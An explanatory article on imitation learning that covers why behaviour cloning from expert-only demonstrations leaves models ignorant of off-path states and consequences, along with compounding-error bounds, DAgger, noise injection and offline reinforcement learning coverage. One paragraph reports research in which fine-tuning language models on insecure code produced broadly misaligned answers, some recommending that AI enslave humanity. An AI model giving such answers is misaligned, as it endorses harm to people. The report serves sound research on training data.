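# What models fail to learn about mistakes when trained only on good behaviour

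## What does a model trained only on good examples see?

In imitation learning, a machine learning model learns a task from recordings of the task being done well. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and one stage of chatbot training works the same way. The recordings may come from a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model. Developers usually remove failed and clumsy attempts so that the model has only good behaviour to copy. The remaining recordings show the situations a competent actor gets into and what the actor does there. They rarely show what other actions would have led to, or how to get out of trouble. This gap is sometimes harmless, but it can also cause the model to fail.

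### States, actions and demonstrations

At each step of a task, the world is in some *state*, the actor picks an *action*, and the world moves to a new state that depends on both. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It can involve chance, such as turning left with probability 0.9 and going straight with probability 0.1. Most tasks also attach a reward or a cost to each step, and one policy is better than another if it collects more reward, or less cost, per episode on average.

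A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states together with the action the *expert* took in each. In robotics, the expert is often a person who steers the machine by joystick or keyboard while a computer logs the states and commands, but it can also be a script or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). In the formal setup of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the expert can be any policy, good or bad, and the demonstrations carry no rewards, so the learner gets states and actions but no information about how well things were going.

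The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. It cuts the recordings into separate pairs of state and action and trains the policy to predict the action from the state, much as one trains an image classifier to predict "cat" from a picture. For a policy π that assigns probabilities, training minimises the loss

L = − Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a recorded state and aᵢ is what the expert did in it. The loss is small when the policy gives the expert's actions high probability. Since the probabilities in any one state sum to 1, raising the expert's action lowers the alternatives taken together. A cloned policy therefore does learn to avoid other actions in the states it has seen. It learns this without any information about what is wrong with them.

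### The same method with text

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage of language-model training that follows this pattern. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it as further training of a pretrained model on a curated set of prompts x and responses y, with the loss − Σ log p(y | x). A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so log p(y | x) is the sum of each token's log probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. If we treat the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action, this loss is the behaviour-cloning loss. Foster and colleagues also describe pretraining this way, where the "expert" is in effect whoever wrote the text.

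Language models that operate software, called agents, have states and actions more like a robot's. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), the state is a web page or a tool's output, and the action is a click, a tool call or a written reply. They report that most current language agents learn by supervised fine-tuning on expert data. In their example, an agent learns to book flights from demonstrations of successful bookings, so its training never includes the error message that follows an invalid date.

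Text differs from robotics in two ways that matter here. First, when a model is only writing, it doesn't need data to learn the effect of an action, because the new state is just the old text plus one token. Unknown consequences arise when a computer runs the text as a command, a website checks it, or a person acts on it. Second, unlike a robot policy trained from scratch, a language model is pretrained on a great deal of text, including accounts of people's mistakes, so it may have learned things that are missing from the fine-tuning data.

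### A corridor beside a drop

Consider a corridor H steps long. From right to left, it has a wall, a walkway, a narrow ledge and a drop. At every step the walker can go forward, left or right. Stepping left from the walkway leads onto the ledge, and stepping right into the wall does nothing. From the ledge, the walker can return to the walkway by stepping right, continue along the ledge by going forward, or fall by stepping left. A walker who falls stays at the bottom. Each step spent on the ledge or at the bottom adds a penalty of 1, and steps on the walkway add none, so the total penalty for an episode is at most H. The expert always walks forward.

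One demonstration is H rows, each holding a position on the walkway and the word "forward". Neither the expert nor the corridor has any randomness, so every further demonstration repeats the same H rows. Leaving out the bottom, where actions make no difference, there are 2H positions with three actions each, or 6H combinations, and the dataset contains only H of them. Its *coverage*, meaning how well it represents the states and actions a given policy would visit, is perfect for the expert and very poor for any policy that strays.

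The rows contain the right action for every position on the walkway. If they are kept in order, they also show that forward from position 7 leads to position 8, but behaviour cloning shuffles the pairs and doesn't use this. The rows don't include the ledge or the bottom, which are *off-path states* that the expert's behaviour never reaches. The *off-path consequences* are missing too, since no row shows where a step to the left or right leads. The costs are also missing, but logging them would hardly have helped because every entry would be zero.

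On the walkway, a step to the left is halfway to a fatal accident, while a step to the right only bumps the learner against a wall. The data contains neither step, so a learner trained only on this data can't tell the dangerous action from the pointless one.

None of this matters if the policy copies the demonstrations perfectly, because it then always goes forward and never reaches the ledge. It matters when the copy is slightly off, or when something pushes the walker sideways. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that the training data covers the demonstrated states but not those that the policy's own errors produce, so a low error on the recordings does not guarantee success in operation. The training loss has no term for the ledge, so what the policy does there depends on how the network happens to generalise. If it keeps going forward,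 a single slip leads to a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. This is a mild case of *compounding error*, where one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and so to further penalties.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Zhang and colleagues name two faults of learning this way: the policy drifts into states the data doesn't cover, and it lacks awareness of what its actions lead to. The corridor has room for a further gap, about costs. That makes three things a model might not know:

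- what to do in an off-path state;
- what an untried action leads to;
- how bad the result is.

These gaps are easy to confuse because a dataset of only successes tends to leave a model with all of them at once. A few changes to the corridor's data will show that a model can have any one of them without the others.

Suppose someone adds H *recovery examples*, one for each position on the ledge, each pairing that position with "step right". Behaviour cloning on the enlarged dataset produces a policy that returns to the walkway whenever it is on the ledge. This policy is fairly safe, but no row in the dataset contains a step to the left from the ledge, so the model has no basis for predicting a fall or estimating how bad it would be.

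If we remove those rows and instead let a robot wander the corridor at random, logging where each action led but no costs, we can use the log to train a *world model*, which learns to predict what happens next given a situation and an action. The model will correctly predict that a step left from the ledge ends at the bottom. In the model, the bottom differs from other places only in that nobody leaves it. The log doesn't show that the bottom should be avoided or what a walker on the ledge should do.

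Suppose instead that a notice at the entrance states that every step spent at the bottom carries a penalty of 1. A model given the notice and the original demonstrations would have the correct penalty for a fall but no information about which step causes one, so it could still walk off the ledge.

A model that can predict outcomes, has the penalty for each and can plan is able to work out the correct action. On the ledge, moving right leads back to walking without penalty, while moving left brings a penalty of 1 for every remaining step. But someone who knows only that "right" is the correct move there can't deduce that there is a drop, or how large the penalty for falling would be. Recovery examples therefore fix less than they seem to, although they may well be enough for a walker who only has to reach the far end.

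A well-known teaching exercise has separate rules for where an action leads and what reward it earns. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), a player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with a cliff along the bottom row between the start and the goal. Stepping into the cliff sends the player back to the start. The rules also give that step a reward of −100, compared with −1 for an ordinary move. A learner told only that a fall leads back to the start would treat it as a delay of about a dozen moves.

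### Why developers leave the bad examples out

Throwing away the failures makes sense because plain behaviour cloning has no way to mark an action as bad. Every recorded action enters the loss as something to imitate. If the demonstrator in the corridor stepped onto the ledge one time in ten, the policy that best fits the recordings would step onto it just as often.

Real demonstrators pass on their faults in this way. They overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and Santana observes that even a flawless imitation of such recordings can perform badly. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) measures the effect by training cloned policies on two simulated robot tasks, using recordings from human operators whom the makers of the dataset had labelled "better" or "worse". On one task, a training set from the worse operators had to be 1.55 times as large to reach the same success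 rate. Most of the difference arose because the clones learned the operators' slowness along with their skill, and many ran out of time. When the researchers raised the time limit from 25 seconds to 100, the ratio fell to 1.11.

*Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each recorded state-action pair by how much it helps a robot policy predict a small set of trusted demonstrations. Filtering out low-quality recordings, including failures, significantly improved the policy.

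Developers of language agents filter training examples with automatic tests. They let a strong model attempt many tasks, keep the runs that succeed and fine-tune a weaker model on those, which is called rejection sampling. *Marathoner* (2026) had a model called Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs and kept only the runs whose results passed every test. This left 40,820 runs for training a much smaller model. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each program, roughly three in four runs were discarded.

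Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested what happens when failed runs are not filtered out. They fine-tuned a coding model on recordings of an agent repairing software, then measured how many problems it could solve on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of that skill. The model solved 30.9% after training on 5,000 successful runs, but 28.5% when 5,000 failed runs were added. This is direct evidence for curation, but the damage was modest, probably because a failed run consists mostly of sensible steps. When the team went through 20 runs by hand, they classed at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones as mistakes, and training on failed runs alone still raised the model's score from 7.0% to about 28%. Their best score, 32.2%, came from keeping the failed runs for the model to read while excluding the steps marked as harmful from the loss.

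Training on bad examples may also cause bad behaviour beyond the subject of those examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models also behaved badly in a broad range of ways unrelated to coding. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Some of the fine-tuned model's misaligned answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. This result gives developers good reason to be strict about what goes into a fine-tuning set.

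The case for strictness applies to imitation, which is only one use for a record. Gao and colleagues advise robot builders to judge quality by the purpose of the training. An episode in which the robot drops a cup is bad for cloning but useful for learning rewards, whereas an episode with a frozen camera is simply broken. What a cloned model misses depends on its data rather than on the loss function itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no direct way to discover behaviour absent from its data, but notes that the same loss can be used with data from any source, including human answers, the results of a search, and runs filtered by reward. In the corridor, H extra rows were enough to get the walker off the ledge, with no change to the method.

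A record of a mistake contains an action that the model might copy, but it also shows situations that good behaviour never reaches. Leaving the record out removes both. In the corridor example, whether this does more harm than good depends on how often the walker strays, whether it can still step back, whether anyone needs the model to predict the fall as well as avoid it, and whether the model has already learned about drops elsewhere.

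## What happens when an imitator makes a small mistake?

A small mistake does little harm if the imitator can get back on track, but a lot if it can't. Suppose a cloned policy walks the corridor of H = 100 steps and slips left onto the ledge with probability ε = 0.001 at each step on the walkway. A little under one in ten episodes will contain a slip.

If the walker never gets back, a slip brings a penalty of 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance of having slipped by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which adds up to an expected penalty of about 4.9 over the 100 steps. If the walker returns after three steps on the ledge, a slip brings a total penalty of 3, and the expected penalty is about 0.3. Doubling the corridor to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected penalty for the walker who never gets back, to 18.8, but only doubles it for the one who returns, to 0.6.

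### The εH² bound

The same reasoning gives a bound for any task in which each step has a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

1. Up to its first disagreement with the expert, the imitator is in states that the expert would also have reached, so its error rate on the expert's states still applies.
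2. The chance of at least one disagreement by a given step is at most the sum of the chances at all the steps so far, which is at most εH.
3. After a disagreement the imitator may be anywhere, and the recordings contain nothing about how to act there. The bound assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. The expected extra cost at any single step is therefore at most εH, and over H steps it is at most εH².

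With J for the expected total cost of an episode, this gives

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + εH²

The bound allows a penalty of 10 for the corridor. The actual penalty is about half that, because slips happen halfway through on average, while the bound counts every slip as if it happened at the start.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and note that some tasks do behave this badly. In one example, a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. With an error rate of 0.001 on correct inputs, their formula gives about 4.7 expected errors over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect later predictions.

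### DAgger

Ignorance of off-path states enters the argument at the third step. Ross and colleagues replace the worst case there with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They then prove

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uεH

where ε is now the error rate in the states that the imitator itself reaches. The proof hands control from the expert to the imitator one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the imitator disagrees with the expert at that step.

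If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with H. If some mistakes are final, u can be as large as H and the bound is no better than before. The corridor has a final mistake, since a second wrong step, taken from the ledge, ends in a fall. If there were a fence along the drop and the expert stepped right whenever he was on the ledge, u would be 1.

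Plain cloning does nothing to keep the error rate low in the states the imitator itself reaches. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), addresses this by also training on those states. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then acts, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action he would have taken there. DAgger adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

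After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of the policies has a cost that exceeds the expert's by at most uεH plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate any policy available to the learner could have achieved on the states from all the rounds. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss and enough episodes per round.

The method is demanding for the expert, who has to stay available throughout training and give good answers about situations he would never have got into. The half-trained policy also has to be allowed to act and make mistakes, which is fine in a video game but dangerous beside a real drop.

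Ross and colleagues tested it on video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, a policy cloned from a person's driving kept driving the kart off the edge. More laps of good driving did not help, because they were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at about one lap per round, the kart never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its recordings had no examples of Mario pressed up against one, and the policy trained only on those recordings often got stuck there. Policies trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free, because earlier ones had got stuck and the planner had labelled those states with the action it would take.

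DAgger helped less on a handwriting task, where it raised a program's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read words letter by letter, using its previous guess as one clue among many. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, so errors compounded less and DAgger had less to prevent.

### Cloning without the horizon penalty

After these results, it seemed natural to conclude that cloning is a poor choice for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that this doesn't follow. Let R be the most reward an episode can yield, n the number of demonstrations, and |Π| the number of policies that the learner chooses among. If the expert is deterministic and is one of those policies, then cloning with the log loss described earlier guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

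reward lost per episode ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not explicitly depend on the episode length, H. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss below a tenth of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the loss grows only linearly with H.

The proof counts episodes that contain a mistake instead of individual wrong steps. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing and any other loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whichever of the two is in control, because they behave identically until they first disagree. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to measure ρ, without data on what happens after the imitator leaves the expert's path.

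If the candidate policies are deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed to rule out the bad ones doesn't depend on episode length. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in 10% of episodes has a 0.9ⁿ chance of matching n demonstrations perfectly, however long they are. Enough demonstrations will therefore almost certainly rule out all such candidates.

The older bound is still true. In the corridor, an ε of 0.001 means a ρ of just under 0.1, and both bounds then allow a penalty of about 10. They differ in how many demonstrations are needed to guarantee a given penalty. The older analysis bounds ε by something proportional to 1/n, then multiplies by H². Each step can be exact on some task, but together they are too pessimistic for log-loss cloning. If the errors are spread out, one to an episode, ε is only ρ/H. If they are concentrated in a few episodes, ε can be as large as ρ,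 but each of those episodes loses at most H.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate for every set of policies, even if it can query the expert. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) repeats that conclusion on the conditions that the total cost of an episode is bounded and the policy shares its parameters across time steps. If a learner fits a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H and the quadratic penalty returns. DAgger can then do better if mistakes are recoverable. Most neural networks use the same weights at every step, so the parameter-sharing condition is usually easy to meet.

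Querying the expert can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, while the second, which can make up for a wrong first action, follows a simple rule. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it with the second.

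### Experts that are random, too complex or noisy

An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. The loss then includes a term of order √(σ² log |Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the outcome. σ² is zero for a deterministic expert and R² at worst. In that worst case, if every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss again grows as H². Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert does not remove this worst case either. The growth is linear in H again if no single action changes the outcome by much.

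The condition that the learner's set of policies contains the expert is more troublesome. A person steering a robot may see things that its cameras miss, and a small language model may be unable to reproduce a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives cases in which some available policy is close to the expert, as measured over whole episodes, but log-loss training picks one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of order H. It also proves that the factor can be this large for any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the objectives used when the learner queries the expert.

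This may explain why extra laps did not improve the kart's driving. Its controller steered by a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a tiny image, and probably no such sum could reproduce a person's driving. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, so the condition held by design. With total reward scaled to a fixed range, the imitator did not lose more reward in longer episodes when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game Beamrider. It did lose more on longer sequences in a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

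Another limit is that the theorem guarantees only performance close to that of whoever made the recordings, faults included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who acts well but whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. The learner has to match the expert without the noise. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations required can grow by a factor of (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 for η = 1% and about 46,000 for η = 10%.

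If each step is noisy with probability η, a recording of H steps is free of noise with probability roughly (1 − η)^H, so the recordings contain many mistakes and almost never show the later states of the good path. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with H.

Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. When the expert made an error with probability 0.2 per token and wrote nonsense after its first error, cloning learned nothing in over a million interactions, while the new method reached perfect accuracy. The usual way of training a language model on its own outputs with a teacher's feedback also failed, so being on-policy was not enough. Cloning learned fastest when the expert made no errors.

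### When actions are numbers

The argument about wrong episodes only works if the imitator can choose exactly the expert's action. A walker with three moves can do that, and so can a language model choosing a token. But an imitator controlling a robot arm or a car has to set a force or an angle, and it will never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner with n samples can reduce its error to about 1/n and still have no chance of matching the exact number. Imitator and expert then disagree at practically every step, so ρ is 1, and the outcome depends on whether these small differences shrink or grow.

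Simchowitz and colleagues study systems where one would expect small mistakes to shrink. The effect of a nudge fades exponentially without any control input, and it also fades when the expert is in control. The researchers still construct tasks on which an imitator's error when it runs for H steps exceeds the achievable training error by a factor of order 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. With discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially with H, as in the εH² bound. The exponential result covers smooth policies that react only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

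A simplified one-dimensional case shows how a small mistake can grow. Let x be the distance from the expert's path, and suppose that each step multiplies x by either +1.1 or −1.1 before the controller adds a correction. An expert who knows the sign can cancel this movement exactly. But he is always on the path, where x = 0, so a learner can't tell the sign from his recordings. If the learner adds a correction of k times x, each step multiplies x by 1.1 + k in the first case and by −1.1 + k in the second, and no k makes both of these smaller than 1 in size. With k = −1.1, the learner returns to the path in one step in the first case, but more than doubles its distance from the path at every step in the second.

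This simple system is unstable on its own. The full construction has at least three dimensions and is built around a pair of two-dimensional systems that the learner must tell apart, both of which are stable on their own. Copying the expert's visible behaviour cancels an interaction between the dimensions that had kept one of the systems stable, and the learner then faces the same dilemma about the sign.

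The learner thus doesn't know an off-path consequence, namely which way the system moves after a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew this could avoid the problem. Making better use of the same recordings doesn't help, because the result holds for any learning algorithm that produces such a policy, even one that is told the costs. If the system may be unstable when left alone, they prove that the error grows exponentially for every kind of policy.

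In a simulation of the full construction, the cloned policy performed worse in operation as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy. The system was designed to cause this failure, and the result doesn't show how often real robots face the same problem.

### Spread-out data, noise and chunks

The construction depends on an expert who never strays in the direction that matters. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's states are spread smoothly around the path in every direction. The policy's error when it runs is then at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a small term for the edges of the distribution. Spread-out recordings include every kind of small deviation and the expert's corrections, so a smooth policy must learn roughly the right corrections to fit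 them well. The expert must be able to stabilize the system, even if the system is unstable on its own.

Good experts don't wander like this on their own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple way to make them do so. During the demonstration, a computer adds a random push to each action before executing it, but records the action the expert intended. In the corridor, this would mean occasionally pushing the expert onto the ledge and recording how he steps back.

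They prove that this prevents exponential growth even in systems that are unstable when left alone, provided that the expert can steady them and that the system and policies are smooth. The recording has to keep the intended action instead of the pushed one. Otherwise the learner copies the noise, which ruined performance in their tests when the pushes were large. Some demonstrations also need to be free of pushes, because pushes shift the average path away from the one the learner should follow.

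On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, even though the expert never saw the states the learner reached. The expert doesn't need to see them because a policy that stays close to the expert's path only has to learn how to recover near it. More noise worked better, up to a point, as long as the recorded actions were the ones the expert intended.

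Action chunking changes how the policy acts without changing the training data. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before it observes the state again. In a system that is stable when left alone, the danger comes from the policy's faulty reactions to deviations, and chunking gives those deviations time to fade before the policy reacts again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that for such systems, with long enough chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times the training error, whatever the horizon. These chunks can still be fairly short. The guarantee doesn't hold if the policy predicts a chunk but executes only the first action. Chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, which is not stable when left alone.

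Researchers dispute how much of chunking's success in practice comes from this. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunking mainly helps policies with a short memory copy experts with a longer one. They trained policies on four simulated tasks, with at least 200 demonstrations each, and let the policies see only the last two frames. When the demonstrator reacted only to the current state, the advantage of long chunks largely disappeared. On a furniture-assembly task, reducing compounding error with a variant of DAgger changed the best chunk length much less than changing the demonstrator did. Policies with a long enough memory did best when they reacted at every step.

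Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that chunks helped on a tool-hanging task even though the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been too few demonstrations or the filtering out of failed ones. The demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and without its failures, the recordings no longer match a rule that depends only on the current state. If filtering was the cause, it made the expert harder to copy.

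### When the missing states matter

An imitator that almost never leaves the situations shown in its demonstrations suffers little harm from not knowing how to act outside them. With discrete actions, enough demonstrations will keep it within those situations if the model can represent the expert, uses the same parameters at every step, and learns from demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants. Under these conditions, the length of a task is not in itself a reason to add examples of mistakes. This protection weakens when the model is too simple to represent the expert or the demonstrations are noisy, and a long task can then hurt performance again.

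When actions are continuous, the imitator is always slightly off the path, so it must be able to correct small deviations. The demonstrations must therefore include some of these deviations, unless the system settles by itself and the policy waits long enough before intervening.

The harm done by the remaining mistakes depends on whether they can be reversed. DAgger and added noise both work by recording how an expert recovers, but no expert can demonstrate how to recover from an irreversible mistake. Further training can only make such mistakes rarer. Judging how rare they need to be requires knowing what they lead to and how bad that is, and expert labels provide neither piece of information.

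## Which consequences can a fixed dataset reveal?

A fixed dataset can show where an action leads if someone took that action during the recording. Anything a learner concludes about other actions depends on assumptions. Two new versions of the corridor, each 100 steps long, illustrate this. In the first, a step to the left leads onto a second walkway that is just as safe, and the walker can step back at any time. In the second, a step to the left goes over the edge, and the walker pays a penalty of 1 for every remaining step. The expert walks forward in both, so every demonstration consists of the same 100 rows.

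A learning method turns a dataset into a policy, so if the safe and dangerous corridors produce identical datasets, it can't learn to step left freely in the first and avoid doing so in the second. More demonstrations don't help, because they are equally likely in both corridors. A learner that starts by giving the drop a probability of 30% should still give it 30% after a million demonstrations. Economists call this a problem of identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that the question is whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

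Copying the expert works in both corridors, so the ambiguity matters only when the learner has to do something else. Suppose an obstacle blocks the walkway at the start, and the learner knows that clearing it carries a penalty of 10. Stepping left around it carries no penalty in the safe corridor and a penalty of 100 in the dangerous one. If the learner steps left with probability p, its average penalty exceeds the minimum possible by 10(1 − p) in the safe corridor and 90p in the dangerous one. At p = 0.1 the excess is 9 in both, and any other p makes it larger in one of them. No method using the demonstrations alone can guarantee a smaller excess in both corridors, but a single row recording a step to the left would show which corridor the learner is in.

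### What the expert's avoidance reveals

One might object that the expert never stepped left, and that a competent person's avoidance is itself evidence. It is, if the learner knows that the expert is competent. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the expert always acts optimally, then at every position on the walkway

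Q(s, forward) ≥ Q(s, left)

This inequality rules out a corridor where the left side is better, but it holds whether the difference between the sides is 0 or 100. It also covers only the positions the expert visited, so the learner has no guidance on the ledge.

The learner can infer more if it has information about how the expert chooses. An expert who picked at random between equally good actions would almost certainly have stepped left at some point in 100 steps. The fact that he never did would suggest that left is worse, though perhaps only by a hundredth of a point.

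An expert who makes mistakes reveals even more, provided that worse mistakes are rarer. In a common model of noisy choice between two actions, the odds of taking the worse one are e^(−g), where g is how much worse it is, in suitable units. If g = 2, the expert would take the worse action about 119 times in 1,000 choices. If the expert never takes it in 1,000 choices, the learner can be fairly confident that g is above about 6, but can't tell whether it is 10 or 100. The estimate also depends on the model of the expert being right.

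When such an expert makes a mistake, the recording shows what happened next, which is better evidence of the consequences than any inference from how often he makes it. But he makes the worst mistakes least often, so the dataset has the least data on the most harmful actions. An expert who made mistakes equally often regardless of the harm would cover them more evenly, but it would be too dangerous to have him demonstrate beside a real drop.

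Structure that many states share can also break the tie. If the learner may assume that the drop runs the whole length of the corridor, it can infer the danger at every other position from one recorded fall at position 3. Rawat describes a similar assumption in pricing, where a customer who buys at $80 would also have bought at any lower price, so the seller can infer her response to lower prices it never offered. But the learner has to get the assumption from a source other than the log. If there is a fence from position 50 onwards, the assumption is wrong there, and a log that covers only position 3 won't correct it. A floor plan, another walker's log or, for a language model, text about similar corridors might correct it.

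### Measuring coverage

The two corridors are an extreme case, since the dataset contains no steps to the left at all. In practice, it may contain a few. Researchers measure how well a dataset covers a policy with the *concentrability coefficient*. Let d(s, a) be the share of its steps that the policy spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability that a row in the dataset contains that pair. Then

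C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all states and actions

The coefficient is 1 if the data matches the policy exactly and larger otherwise, because both sets of shares add up to 1. It is infinite if the policy does something the data never contains. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use only the best policy's coefficient. Much of the earlier work required a limit on the coefficient of every possible policy, so the data had to cover everything any policy might do.

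The original corridor shows how different these requirements are. With H = 100, it has 600 combinations of position and action, excluding the bottom. With the expert's own data, C is 1 for the expert and infinite for any policy that ever steps left. With data spread evenly over all 600 combinations, C is 6 for the expert and 600 for a walker who spends the whole episode bumping into the wall at the start. The coefficient for all policies is therefore at least 600 with this data.

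Mixing data from two policies gives a middle course. If a share α of the rows comes from another policy and the rest from the expert, then

μ = (1 − α) · d(expert) + α · d(other)

Neither term can be negative, so for any pair, μ is at least (1 − α) times the expert's share and at least α times the other policy's share. C is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) for the expert and 1/α for the other policy. These limits are 1.11 and 10 when α = 0.1, and 1.01 and 100 when α = 0.01.

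Adding a small share of other data thus barely reduces the coverage of the expert, while the other policy's coefficient may fall from infinity to a manageable number. Data from the expert alone, though ideal for copying the expert, can be useless for judging an alternative. The added data covers only what the other policy does. If that policy steps onto the ledge and always carries on forward, the log shows the consequences of walking along the ledge, but not how to get off it.

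Coverage also depends on where an episode begins. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* that C can exceed 1 even when the expert acted perfectly, if the starting conditions change between recording and use. If a walker starts on the ledge, even the best policy has an infinite C with respect to the expert's data. Steier (2025) states in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when C is infinite, a learner can't reliably improve its policy without further assumptions.

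### The limit on expert data

*Offline reinforcement learning* looks for the best policy using a fixed dataset that includes rewards, without trying any actions itself. In the worst case, it can't get more out of expert data than cloning does, even though it uses rewards and cloning doesn't.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for tasks with a finite number of states, S, and a dataset of N independent rows, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step, so that 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon H. For every method there is a task on which its expected loss of reward, relative to the best policy, is at least of the order

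S·H²/N + √(S·(C − 1)·H³/N)

up to the maximum possible loss. Here C is the best policy's coefficient. With pure expert data, C = 1 and the second term disappears, but the first remains.

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar limit, S·H/N, for tasks in which the total reward of an episode can't exceed 1. Cloning reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss comes from states so rare that the dataset misses them. Neither cloning nor offline reinforcement learning has data on these states, so both choose at random there, unless we assume that the learner can generalise from other states.

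This limit is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that cloning need not get worse on longer tasks, even though it contains H. N is the number of single steps, and n demonstrations of H steps contain nH of them, so S·H/N equals S/n. If a policy is a table that assigns one of A actions to each state, log |Π| in Foster and colleagues' bound is S·log A, and the two results agree apart from the factor log A.

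### What mixed data adds

When C is clearly above 1, the second term of Rashidinejad and colleagues' limit dominates for large N. It shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving the loss takes four times as many rows instead of twice as many. Avoiding this slowdown doesn't require keeping bad data out, because a learner that knows which rows came from the expert can set the others aside. The rate is slower largely because the learner has to work out from the rewards which actions were good.

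Cloning the whole mixture is worse, because it doesn't use the rewards. Kumar and colleagues' bound for cloning contains a term (C − 1)·H/2, which more data doesn't reduce. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a permanent loss can actually occur, even in single-step tasks, for a learner that takes the most common action in each state. If the bad rows are concentrated in a few states, they can outnumber the expert's rows there, and the learner loses at least C − 1 however much data it has. With a tenth of the rows from a bad policy, this could happen in states that make up about 11% of what the learner meets.

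Offline methods can keep improving on the same mixture. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse one that lowers its estimate of an action's value more when there are fewer records of that action. They prove that its loss is at most of order √(S·C·H⁵/N). If C is within about 1/N of 1, the loss falls at the faster rate of 1/N.

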